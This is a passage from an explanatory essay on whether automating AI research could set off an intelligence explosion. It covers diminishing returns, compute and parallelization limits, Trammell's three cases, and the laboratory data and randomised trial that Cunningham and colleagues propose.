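An acceleration can also stop early. In the earlier example, where two processes each use half of the compute, a 1 per cent improvement in one process at first raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After that process has improved tenfold, another 1 per cent improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.09 per cent. A laboratory that passes the test when the acceleration starts could therefore fail it a year later.

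A shortage of training compute could also end a spurt. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which $C = \min(A, T) \times T$, where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability while $A$ is below $T$, but once $A$ reaches $T$ they do nothing until the laboratory can afford larger training runs. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and an AI with no prospect of more chips would look for different algorithms.

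### Passing the test today

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that a product above 1 today is only limited evidence that an explosion will follow. Whether growth would head for infinity depends on how the feedback changes from then on, which a measurement at one moment can't show. It also depends on how long each round takes. If every round takes at least a month, AI can go through at most twelve a year, and twelve finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. The essay considers it more plausible that growth would speed up from the pace of human research and then level off at a much faster pace.

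This affects what forecasters can conclude from the 15 per cent figure, but not the figure itself, which concerns whether growth speeds up now.

A different problem, raised earlier, is that only so many researchers may be able to work usefully at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, distinguishes three cases, depending on how fast better ways of dividing and combining the work raise that limit:

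- If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual test still applies.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Past data don't distinguish between these cases, because there were so few researchers that the limit rarely mattered. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time.

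### The numbers still missing

Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for data on training compute, the spending figures mentioned earlier, and staff numbers by seniority. They want the staff breakdown because a company's headcount is a poor guide to how many researchers it has. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several sizes of training run would show whether 6.5 is the right figure for algorithms as well as for compute. They also want to know how much more cheaply a laboratory can raise money when its models improve, which matters for the economic loops. Readers can try other values in *RSI Simulator*, a web game and model explorer from the investment firm Paradigm.

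To test the most uncertain link, they ask for a randomised trial that measures how much extra capability raises productivity. A laboratory could give some researchers its newest model and leave others with an older one. If the models were only one ECI point apart, the trial would have to distinguish the estimated gain of 9 per cent from the threshold of 15 per cent, which would be hard because research results vary so much. A gap of 4.5 points would make the difference easier to detect, since the newer model would raise research effort about 1.5-fold at the estimated rate and double it at the threshold.
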